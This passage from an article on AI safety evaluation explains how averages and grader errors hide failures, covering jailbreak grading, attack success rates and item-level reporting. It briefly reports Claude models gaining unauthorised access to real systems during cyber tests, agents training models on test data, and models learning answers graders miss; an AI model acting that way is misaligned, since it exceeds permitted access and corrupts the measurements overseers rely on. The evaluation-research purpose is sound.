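Averaging over benchmarks hid other changes. Llama's combined safety score rose by 0.9 points with map-reduce, a figure that included both the 18.8-point gain on sycophancy and a fall in refusals of harmful prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%. In another scaffold, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, checking the first answer for bias and other faults. Average accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous items rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, while accuracy on the disambiguated items fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A developer who looked only at the ambiguous items would have concluded that the critic made the models fairer.

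These scores can drop without a model becoming less safe. With map-reduce, the model usually didn't see the multiple-choice options while it worked on the smaller questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama, recovered nothing.

Averages over model families can also mislead, although opposing changes don't always cancel as fully as they first appear to. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports that, from one generation to the next, attack success rates rose by 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen, for an average rise of only 1.5 points. However, these changes don't match the paper's own rates for each model, which imply rises of about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, a fall of about 12 for Pixtral, and almost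 no change for Qwen. On those figures, the average rise is at least 6 points.

### How repeatable is a composite?

Gringras also asked whether a combined safety score would rank models the same way if an evaluator chose different benchmarks and scaffolds. He calculated a generalizability coefficient, which is

variance between models / (variance between models + variance due to the choice of tests)

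A value of 1 means the choice of tests makes no difference to how the models compare, and a value of 0 means the score contains no stable differences between models.

The estimated coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. At that coefficient, the choice of tests adds a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. An evaluator who found one model 3 points safer than another could therefore easily get the opposite result with four other benchmarks.

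The first version of the paper estimated the coefficient at 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that a composite could not be trusted. Gringras later excluded faulty data, including 2,000 sycophancy records from the wrong Gemini model. The revised estimate is higher, which weakens the original claim but doesn't show that the composite can be trusted. The interval includes values that most researchers would consider good, and it is wide because the calculation uses only five models and four benchmarks. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give 0.51, so adding more tests of the same kind would help only gradually.

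### The case for a single number

Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can be good enough for ranking models by overall safety. Someone who has to choose one of 80 models can't easily compare 80 tables. A ranking may also remain reliable despite considerable disagreement between the parts, if they are positively correlated.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for using one score per benchmark. They applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks and found that a small selection of items could closely reproduce the full ranking, with at least 80% fewer responses on every benchmark where close agreement was possible. They also argue that ability estimates help when a benchmark is saturated. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated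 abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

The small selections reproduce the ranking on one benchmark, which is useful only if that benchmark measures the right thing. Spagliardi and colleagues don't estimate a single ability across all six benchmarks, because the benchmarks test different kinds of harm. The ability estimates also add little new information about saturated models. On a benchmark with 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 already mean 43 failures and one failure. The ability scale makes that difference easier to see, but it doesn't show what the failures were.

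Choosing items by how well they rank models can remove important items. Both studies discard items on which the tested models hardly differ. If every earlier model refused a request for a nerve agent recipe, that request would be dropped because it doesn't help rank them, and the test would then miss a new model that answered it.

An evaluator saves little by reporting only an average if short tests are enough to estimate each ability separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three factors, using less than 2% of the full set of items in total. These tests ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full set did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. For contextual harm, though, the chosen items were hardly better than a random selection.

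A developer can decide whether to release a model by setting a limit for each kind of failure and releasing the model only if it meets all of them. A single threshold makes the release rule clear and harder to bend afterwards, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't require a single score.

### Weights and limits

A composite can avoid cancellation within a single model if it counts failures instead of subtracting them. For refusals, the simplest version is

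loss = w₁ × harmful compliances + w₂ × over-refusals

If both weights are positive, every additional mistake increases the loss, so no mistake can offset another. Averaging a harmful-request score and an over-refusal score works the same way, with equal weights. In a refusal rate, however, wrongly refusing a harmless request can offset wrongly answering a harmful one.

The table compares four models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The loss again counts a harmful compliance as ten times as bad as an over-refusal. The last column applies limits of at most 5 harmful compliances and 20 over-refusals.

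| Model | Harmful compliances | Over-refusals | Refusal rate | Average score | Loss | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 110 | No |
| X | 2 | 18 | 58% | 90% | 38 | Yes |
| Y | 18 | 2 | 42% | 90% | 182 | No |
| Z | 0 | 38 | 69% | 81% | 38 | No |

The refusal rate makes model W look perfect. W, X and Y have the same average score but clearly different losses. However, X and Z have the same loss, because Z's 20 extra over-refusals add as much to the loss as X's two harmful compliances.

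If a developer replaced X with Z, the loss would not change, although the new model would be safer on harmful requests and much less useful on harmless ones. Positive weights therefore prevent failures from canceling in one model's total, but not in the difference between two models. To detect a trade between versions, an evaluator must compare their harmful compliances and over-refusals separately. Even then, a new version can fix mistakes on some items and make equally many of the same kind on others, which leaves the count unchanged.

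Weights also don't prevent dilution. If harmful compliances include both mild insults and instructions for making weapons, giving them all the same weight can hide a serious problem among many trivial ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that evaluators should justify the weights in any combined score.

Separate limits prevent a low rate of one failure from offsetting a high rate of another, but each added limit makes an acceptable model more likely to exceed at least one by chance. Suppose a developer sets limits for 20 categories, and an acceptable model has a 5% chance of exceeding each one. If the results are independent, the model has a 64% chance of exceeding at least one. The developer can reduce false alarms by testing more items in each category, or by repeating the test with new items wherever a model exceeds a limit.

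## Grader mistakes that balance in the total

Like most safety scores, limits on harmful compliances and over-refusals depend on a grader's marks. The grader's mistakes can cancel out even in a simple pass rate.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, and 100 of them are harmful. The grader misses 45 of the harmful responses and flags 45 of the harmless ones as harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
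|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reported harmful rate of 10% is correct, but 45 of the 100 flagged responses are harmless, and 45 harmful responses passed. The grader's 91% accuracy does little to reveal the problem, because a grader that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.50.

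### When the true rate changes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, here 55%. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, here 855/900, or 95%. If θ is the true harmful rate, then as shares of all responses

- misses = θ(1 − sensitivity)
- false alarms = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)
- reported rate = θ + false alarms − misses

The reported rate is right when misses equal false alarms. For an imperfect grader with a fixed sensitivity and specificity, that happens at only one true rate:

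θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

In the example, this is 0.05/(0.45 + 0.05), or 10%. The table shows what the same grader would report for 1,000 responses from other models.

| True rate | Misses | False alarms | Reported rate | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| 2% | 9 | 49 | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 45 | 45 | 10% | 55% |
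| 40% | 180 | 30 | 25% | 88% |

A developer who checked the grader on the 10% model would find the total correct and might trust the grader on the other models. It would then make the safer model look three times as harmful as it is, and the most dangerous one look much safer than it is. It would also understate progress. Cutting the true rate from 10% to 2% removes four fifths of the harmful responses, but the reported rate falls only to 6%.

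Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the last column, which is sensitivity × θ divided by the reported rate. When a disease is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is fairly specific.

The direction of a real grader's error can change in the same way. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six graders on two sets of jailbreak responses that people had already marked. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On the first set, where about 53% of the responses were harmful, its published percentages imply 20 misses and 11 false alarms, so it underestimated the harmful rate. On the second set, where 22% were harmful, they imply 6 misses and 10 false alarms,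 so it overestimated the rate. Its sensitivity and specificity were nearly the same on both sets.

### Correcting the total

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the two ways a response can be flagged:

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + θ(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

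and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the model with a reported rate of 6%, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.50, or 2%. For the model with a reported rate of 25%, it is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.50, or 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models, and adds a confidence interval.

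Correcting the total from 6% to 2% doesn't change the grader's marks on individual responses. The developer now knows that about 20 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, but not which ones. Eleven are among the 60 flagged responses and nine are among the 940 that passed.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates harmful from harmless responses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when J is zero, because the grader then flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. A small J also magnifies chance variation. In the example J is 0.50, so the correction doubles the standard error of the reported rate, even if the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

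The evaluator has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from human-marked responses. If the true specificity were 95% but the estimate were 93%, the correction would turn a reported rate of 6% into −2%. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, got similarly impossible rates when checking whether films recommended by language models were in a catalogue. With only three human-marked examples of films outside the catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

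The choice of responses to mark also affects the measured sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator in the worked case has people mark all 100 flagged responses and a random 100 of the other 900. They will find 55 harmful responses among the flagged ones and about five among the unflagged ones. The grader seems to have caught 55 of 60, a sensitivity of 92%, when the true figure is 55%. Counting each sampled unflagged response nine times corrects the error.

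*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a grader's error rates can transfer from one set of responses to another. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, in plain form and rewritten as jailbreaks. On a set of responses marked by humans, the grader missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, yet the reported harmful rates were 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Correcting the reported rates for those errors gives impossible harmful rates of −59% and −42%. The grader must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark responses than on the human-marked ones, and its true error rates on the benchmark are unknown.

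Maple and colleagues warn against treating the harmful rates as precise. They grade each model by dividing its rate by a reference model's, and they expect this to remove part of the error that all models share. But division doesn't remove false alarms. In the table above, the most dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as the 2% model, but its reported rate is only about 4 times as high.

When a grader flags no failures, the formula gives a corrected failure rate that is zero or negative, however many failures there were. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a grader reported no failures in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

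### How often safety graders are wrong

Several safety evaluation studies compare a grader's marks with human marks. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) covers harmful requests reworded in different tenses and languages, and *SARSteer* (2025) covers models that take audio input. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The table also includes two graders from Mu's study, with error counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column is twice the smaller of the two error counts.

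| Grader or study | Responses | Misses | False alarms | Error in reported rate (points) | Mistakes that cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, first set | 400 | 20 | 11 | −2.3 | 22 |
| JADES, second set | 330 | 6 | 10 | +1.2 | 12 |
| JailbreakBench, second set | 330 | 18 | 30 | +3.6 | 36 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 26 | 10 | −5.9 | 20 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 3 | 43 | +8.0 | 6 |
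| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 855 | 4 | 35 | +3.6 | 8 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 2 | 112 | +12.9 | 4 |

On the second set, the JailbreakBench grader made 48 mistakes and JADES made 16. Its reported rate was only 2.4 points higher, because three quarters of its mistakes cancelled each other out. Mu ran five of the six graders on the same language model, so the results may differ from those of the developers' released versions. The teams behind JADES and one other grader also built the two test sets, which may favour their ideas of what counts as a jailbreak.

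*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because its grader mislabeled more harmful responses as safe than safe responses as harmful. Humans judged about 72% of the checked responses harmful, and the grader was wrong on about 13% of both the harmful and the safe ones. With equal error rates, the grader underestimates the success rate only when more than half the responses are harmful. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the same grader would report about 20%.

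Graders of frontier models also make mistakes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their grader on 600 attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the grader missed a third of the successes of every biological jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67%. Ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed the threshold, so the misses can't be spread that evenly, but others may have fallen short only because of grading errors. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the ranking of models still holds because the grader's error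 rates were similar across models.

Comparing a grader's total with a human total can't reveal mistakes that cancel out. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people marked 136 of 300 responses unsafe and the grader marked 150, and calls the two closely consistent. The totals would be the same whether the grader and the people disagreed on 14 responses or on 286.

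Human marks can also be wrong. In the MLCommons study, nine reviewers agreed closely on the first 40 responses (0.88 on its reliability measure), but a single person marked the rest. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.69, so some of the grader's apparent mistakes may be human mistakes.

### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often use one grader for all the models they compare, hoping that its errors will affect every model equally. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why they may not. Two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The grader must therefore miss 24% of the successful attacks on the first system and count 16% of the failed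 ones as successes. On the second, it must miss 10% of the successful attacks and count 30% of the failed ones as successes.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, 9.7% of responses without memory and 20.7% with memory were unsafe by human judgment, a gap of 11 points. The grader marked 13.3% and 33.6% as unsafe, a gap of 20 points. Memory did make the agents less safe, but nearly half of the measured effect came from the grader's extra false alarms.

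Different graders can also favour different models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had two commonly used graders mark the same 5.27 million responses. The two graders' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and the gap varied even among four models derived from the same original. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports a difference of about 30% between two newer graders on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

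Better grading doesn't make success rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack succeeded if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one had only one response. They also question whether the prompts in some studies are harmful. In one set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, they judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case.

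Correcting pass rates for grader error can make a comparison between two models worse if the evaluator uses the same error rates for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, and the shared correction widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53).

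Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left almost no information. With one grader, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the human-marked sample for each model:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

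The weight λ shrinks when the grader is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human marks. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

### Rankings and single responses

Agreement on a ranking is weak evidence of agreement on single responses. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and J is above zero, the reported rate always rises with the true rate. The grader will then rank the models correctly, apart from chance errors, even if it gets many responses wrong.

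*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, comes close to this case. Three graders ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.98, but their kappas on single items were only 0.53 to 0.64. Raw agreement was 94% to 96%, but each grader passed about 90% of the items, so chance alone would produce about 85%.

Rankings can change when the grader changes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models choose the better of two responses in 4,000 comparisons on which a person had already voted. They predicted that agreement on single comparisons would be low but that the rankings of the nine systems would be stable. Agreement was low, but the rankings were not stable.

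| Grader | Kappa with human votes | Pairs of systems ranked differently from people (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku disagreed with many individual votes but produced nearly the same ranking as people did. Luna's ranking was little better than a random order. These were judgments of quality, not safety. The kappas were low partly because a single person's vote is hard to predict.

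Adding a second grader caught only some mistakes. Humans picked a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of those pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of the seven wrong verdicts, but left verdicts on just eight pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree removed nothing, because both were wrong on the same pair.

### If only the rate matters

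Someone who needs only the total can reasonably prefer a grader whose errors balance. Ravikumar argues for this when measuring how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that don't exist. The available graders scored almost the same on the usual accuracy measure, so he chose one based on the error in its reported rate. On 201 human-marked items, it wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 16. These mistakes partly cancelled, so the rate was off by only 4 percentage points. He adds that choosing a grader this way limits the error in the rate but does not make the individual marks dependable.

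In his results for Amazon toys, the reported rate was only 1.3 points off the human one, closer than in either of the other catalogues. But the grader was wrong on 22% of the toys, by far its highest error rate. The published figures imply 8 wrong acceptances and 9 wrong rejections, which almost completely cancelled out.

The errors balance in the total only while the true rate stays near the point where the balance was checked. Most safety teams also use the individual marks. In the worked example, someone looking for the model's weaknesses would read 100 flagged responses, 45 of them harmless, and never see 45 harmful ones that the grader missed. If the misses cluster in one subject, as they did in biology for Timm and colleagues, the team may conclude that the model is safest in the subject where the grader misses the most harmful responses.

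Training on the grader's marks can make the model worse. If a developer penalises flagged responses and rewards the rest, the model is penalised for 45 harmless answers, which pushes it towards over-refusal, and rewarded for 45 harmful ones. It may also learn to give the kinds of harmful answer that the grader misses. The grader's sensitivity would then fall, and the reported rate would improve without the model becoming any safer.

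The grader's mistakes also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose a new version is exactly as harmful as the old one on every item, but its answers are worded differently, so the grader's mistakes on the two versions are unrelated. About 50 of the 100 harmful items and 86 of the 900 harmless ones would change their mark, which is nearly 14% of all items. If the new version does fix a harmful response, the marks will show the fix only when the grader flagged the old response and passes the new one. The chance of that is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52%.

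## What evaluators should report

The case for reporting safety results item by item depends on four claims:

- Decisions about a model depend on which items it fails as well as how many.
- An average doesn't contain that information.
- Evaluators can afford to collect it.
- Publishing it does more good than harm.

The claim that averages can hide opposing failures follows from arithmetic. Models A and B from the section on repeated attempts both fail 5% of the time, but one occasionally fails on each item, while the other always fails on a few items. The remaining claims hold in many cases but not all.

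### When an average is enough

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

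That is one incident in 120 million transcripts. An earlier search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, but it covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, almost entirely because of which transcripts the company counted. Readers cannot tell from either rate what the models did or how serious it was. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures of such incidents.

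An average failure rate is the right summary if every failure does about the same harm, the harms add up, and the test items occur in the same proportions as in real use. For example, a company that pays a fixed refund for every wrong answer needs only the average to set its refund budget.

Few safety benchmarks have the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of ordinary questions and half of trick questions. Model M fails 2% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the trick questions, and model N fails 4% and 18%. Both average 11%. If only 1% of real questions are trick questions, M will fail 2.2% of real questions and N will fail 4.1%. Yu and colleagues calculated that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk once an evaluator accounts for how common each kind of request is. Anyone with the results for each category can recalculate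 the average for their own mix of requests.

Harm also doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of failures. An attacker who already has working instructions for a weapon gains little from a second copy, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the number of successes.

Sometimes a model has to get two things right together. Solanke describes NESSiE, a benchmark that pairs a request for forbidden information with a request for authorised information and includes a score for handling both correctly. A model that passes 90% of each kind of request may pass both in anywhere from 80% to 90% of the pairs. Evaluators need the results for each pair to find the exact figure, because the two averages give only this range.

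### Several summaries instead of one

A critic could accept all this and still see no need for item-level data, because a few well-chosen summaries answer most of evaluators' questions. For example, the two error rates are enough to rebuild the whole 100-prompt table. This is a fair point, and for most readers a page of summaries is more useful than a file with thousands of rows. The accompanying table matches common questions to the summaries that answer them.

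| Question | Summary to report | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse too much or too little? | Over-refusals and harmful compliances, as separate rates | Prompts sorted into harmful and harmless |
| How much did results on single items change? | Mean absolute change, with its noise floor | Repeated runs of both versions |
| How much worse did the worst-affected items get? | Mean change over the worst tenth, chosen with half of the runs and measured with the other half | Repeated runs of both versions |
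| Do a few items cause most of the failures? | Distribution of the items' failure probabilities | Many runs per item |
| Can a persistent attacker succeed? | Success within k attempts, with k stated | At least k attempts per item |
| Can users rely on stated probabilities? | Calibration error together with resolution | Stated probabilities and outcomes |
| Can readers rely on the marks? | The grader's misses and false alarms, for each model | A sample marked by people |

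Summaries only cover questions that somebody thought to ask. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an old test of simple deduction. In a typical item, the model is told which animals fear which others and that Emily is a wolf, and it must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by how different models' results varied on them, and the groups turned out to match the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another.

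Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf" scores higher on the wolf items and lower on the sheep items, so its average can look like moderate skill at deduction. Nobody would have planned to score each animal separately, but the pattern was easy to find in the item-level results.

### A sample report

Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 100 prompts 50 times on the old version of the model and 50 times on the new one. The figures below are invented but keep the totals of the original example. On average, the new version answers 10 of the 50 harmful prompts and refuses 10 of the 50 harmless ones.

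| Measure | Result for the new version |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliances | 20% of runs on harmful prompts (95% interval: 10% to 30%) |
| Over-refusals | 20% of runs on harmless prompts (95% interval: 9% to 31%) |
| Harmful prompts, by how often the model answered | 7 always, 3 about half the time, 15 about a tenth of the time, 25 never |
| Harmless prompts, by how often the model refused | 9 always, 5 about a fifth of the time, 36 never |
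| Harmful prompts answered within 10 attempts | 40% |
| Change in pass rate since the old version | 0 points (80% for both) |
| Prompts that reliably improved | 3 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Prompts that reliably got worse | 1 harmful, 3 harmless |
| Mean absolute change | 9.3 points (noise floor: 1.3) |
| Change over the worst tenth of prompts | −40 points |
| Grader, on 200 responses to harmful prompts | Missed 2 of 40 harmful compliances, wrongly flagged 3 of 160 refusals |
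| Grader, on 200 responses to harmless prompts | Missed 1 of 40 over-refusals, wrongly flagged 2 of 160 answers |

A conventional report would give a refusal rate of 50%, exactly on target, and an unchanged pass rate. But the old version answered harmful prompts in 24% of runs and refused harmless ones in 16%, so the update reduced the first kind of mistake and increased the second by the same amount.

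The intervals are wide because they account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the evaluator had treated the 2,500 runs on harmful prompts as independent, the interval for harmful compliances would have been 18% to 22% and would have applied only to these 50 prompts.

With the list of failure rates, developers can start by reading the seven harmful prompts that the model always answers and looking for what those prompts have in common. The 15 that it answers about a tenth of the time contribute little to the average, but they are the main reason an attacker with ten attempts succeeds on twice as many prompts as an attacker with one. The prompts that the model never answered were run only 50 times each, so any of them could still have a failure probability of up to about 6%.

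Correcting for the grader's mistakes lowers both failure rates only slightly, from 20% to about 19.5%. There is no row for calibration because the model didn't state any probabilities.

A full report should also grade the severity of each failure. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. They point to established scales in other fields, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. They also recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", and stating which risks the test leaves out. Only 72 of the benchmarks specify the risks they cover.

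### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's publications on the Claude models include several of these summaries, though not always for the same test, and its public announcements are much less detailed than its system cards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure corresponds to a row total in the 100-prompt table. Users can infer from it that false alarms affect fewer than one session in 20, but not how many dangerous sessions the safeguards miss. In 1,000 sessions, 40 triggers could be 35 false alarms and 5 real threats, or the reverse.

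In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports prompt injection results both per attempt and per scenario. It also compares false alarms across models. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. For the repeated malicious coding requests, however, Anthropic reports only the average.

Anthropic sometimes reports the worst case instead of the average. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise in which teams of people worked with Mythos 5.2. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest score is a better summary than the mean here, because a single workable plan could be dangerous even if the others were poor.

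### What it costs

Computing is cheap for short prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 500, then 5,000 responses cost $108. Grading them with a model of the same price adds $60, if the grader reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each response. The sample report, which covers two versions of the model, would therefore cost less than $350 in computing. Human marking is probably the largest expense, since 400 responses at two minutes each take more than 13 hours.

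Evaluating agents costs far more. At the same prices, one attempt at a long task that uses a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $10, so running each of 100 tasks 50 times on two versions costs $100,000. An evaluator with a smaller budget has to decide which tasks to repeat.

Evaluators can run every prompt a few times and then repeat only those with mixed results. For the new version in the sample report, five runs of each prompt would give mixed results on about 12 prompts. Running each of those another 45 times would bring the total to about 1,050 runs instead of 5,000. But about nine of the 15 harmful prompts that the model answers a tenth of the time would pass all five runs, so the evaluator would not run them again.

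Reducing runs is safer on items where a rare failure does little damage. If the evaluator runs every harmful prompt 50 times, and gives the harmless ones extra runs only after mixed results, the total is about 2,900 runs. This would very probably catch all 15 of those harmful prompts, but would miss one or two occasional over-refusals. The evaluator should also do more runs on items whose results seem to have changed since the last version, and estimate the size of the change from the new runs alone, because the first runs were the reason for choosing the item.

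Adaptive testing saves much more, but it serves a different purpose. After each response, the method used by Spagliardi and colleagues picks the next item with the largest value of

a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the estimated chance that the model responds safely. This value is highest when P is 50%. At the same discrimination, an item that the model fails 1% of the time scores about 25 times lower than one that it fails half the time, so the method tends to skip the items with rare failures.

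Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of up to 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. A test that short contains about six prompts and covers at most six categories. They also set a modest standard for success: the short test had to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.90. A test that swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list would still have a correlation of 0.94. Adaptive testing is a good way to sort many models quickly, and the money it saves could pay for repeated runs of the most dangerous prompts.

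Whatever the budget, evaluators should report how many times they ran each item, so that readers know which failure probabilities the test could rule out.

Publishing the data takes less work than collecting it, because the responses already exist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists the remaining tasks as converting the data to a common format, validating it, checking its quality and uploading it. Advocates of these releases concede that a shared archive also needs long-term funding and upkeep. Safety benchmarks have a poor record of upkeep. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of 195 benchmarks as stale, along with 96 of their datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

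### Leaked items and dangerous answers

The most common objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data, so later models may do well because they have seen the test. The risk is real. Solanke describes a benchmark in which AI agents had to improve other models using a fixed amount of computing power, and some of the agents trained those models on the test data.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't check a secret test for mislabelled prompts or find patterns like the one in bAbI. Defenders of item-level release argue that a public list of test items helps developers remove them from training data and helps others investigate suspected leaks. They also accept compromises, such as keeping some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay. Keeping some items back can also help detect leaks. If an evaluator randomly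 publishes half of the items and later models do much better on that half than on the secret one, the public items have probably leaked.

Evaluators can also publish the results without the prompts. A file that gives each prompt's code, category, severity and number of failures in 50 runs would let readers recalculate most of the sample report. They still couldn't check whether someone had labelled a harmful prompt as harmless.

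The argument for full public release fails for evaluations that involve weapons or serious cyberattacks. The text of a successful attack may work for anyone who copies it, and a response that contains weapons instructions is harmful in itself. Attackers could learn which topics a model handles worst even from item results without text. Developers can publish summaries immediately, add item results without text after they have fixed the weaknesses, and show the full records only to auditors.

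### Public archives

Large archives already exist for less dangerous material. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, run by a lab at Stanford University, holds 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. OpenEval, the archive behind the call for standardised releases, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Both follow a practice from the study of human tests, where the Item Response Warehouse collects openly licensed datasets in a single format, with each record linking one person's response to one item.

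The Stanford archive includes safety results from HELM. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* covers 81 models on 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and its *Anthropic Red Team* covers 81 models on 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The same archive has more than 200,000 items, including the text of attacks, from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked AI email assistants. Another dataset, OS-Harm, records separately whether an agent acted safely and whether it finished its task, so readers can tell an agent that did the job safely from one that caused no harm because it achieved nothing.

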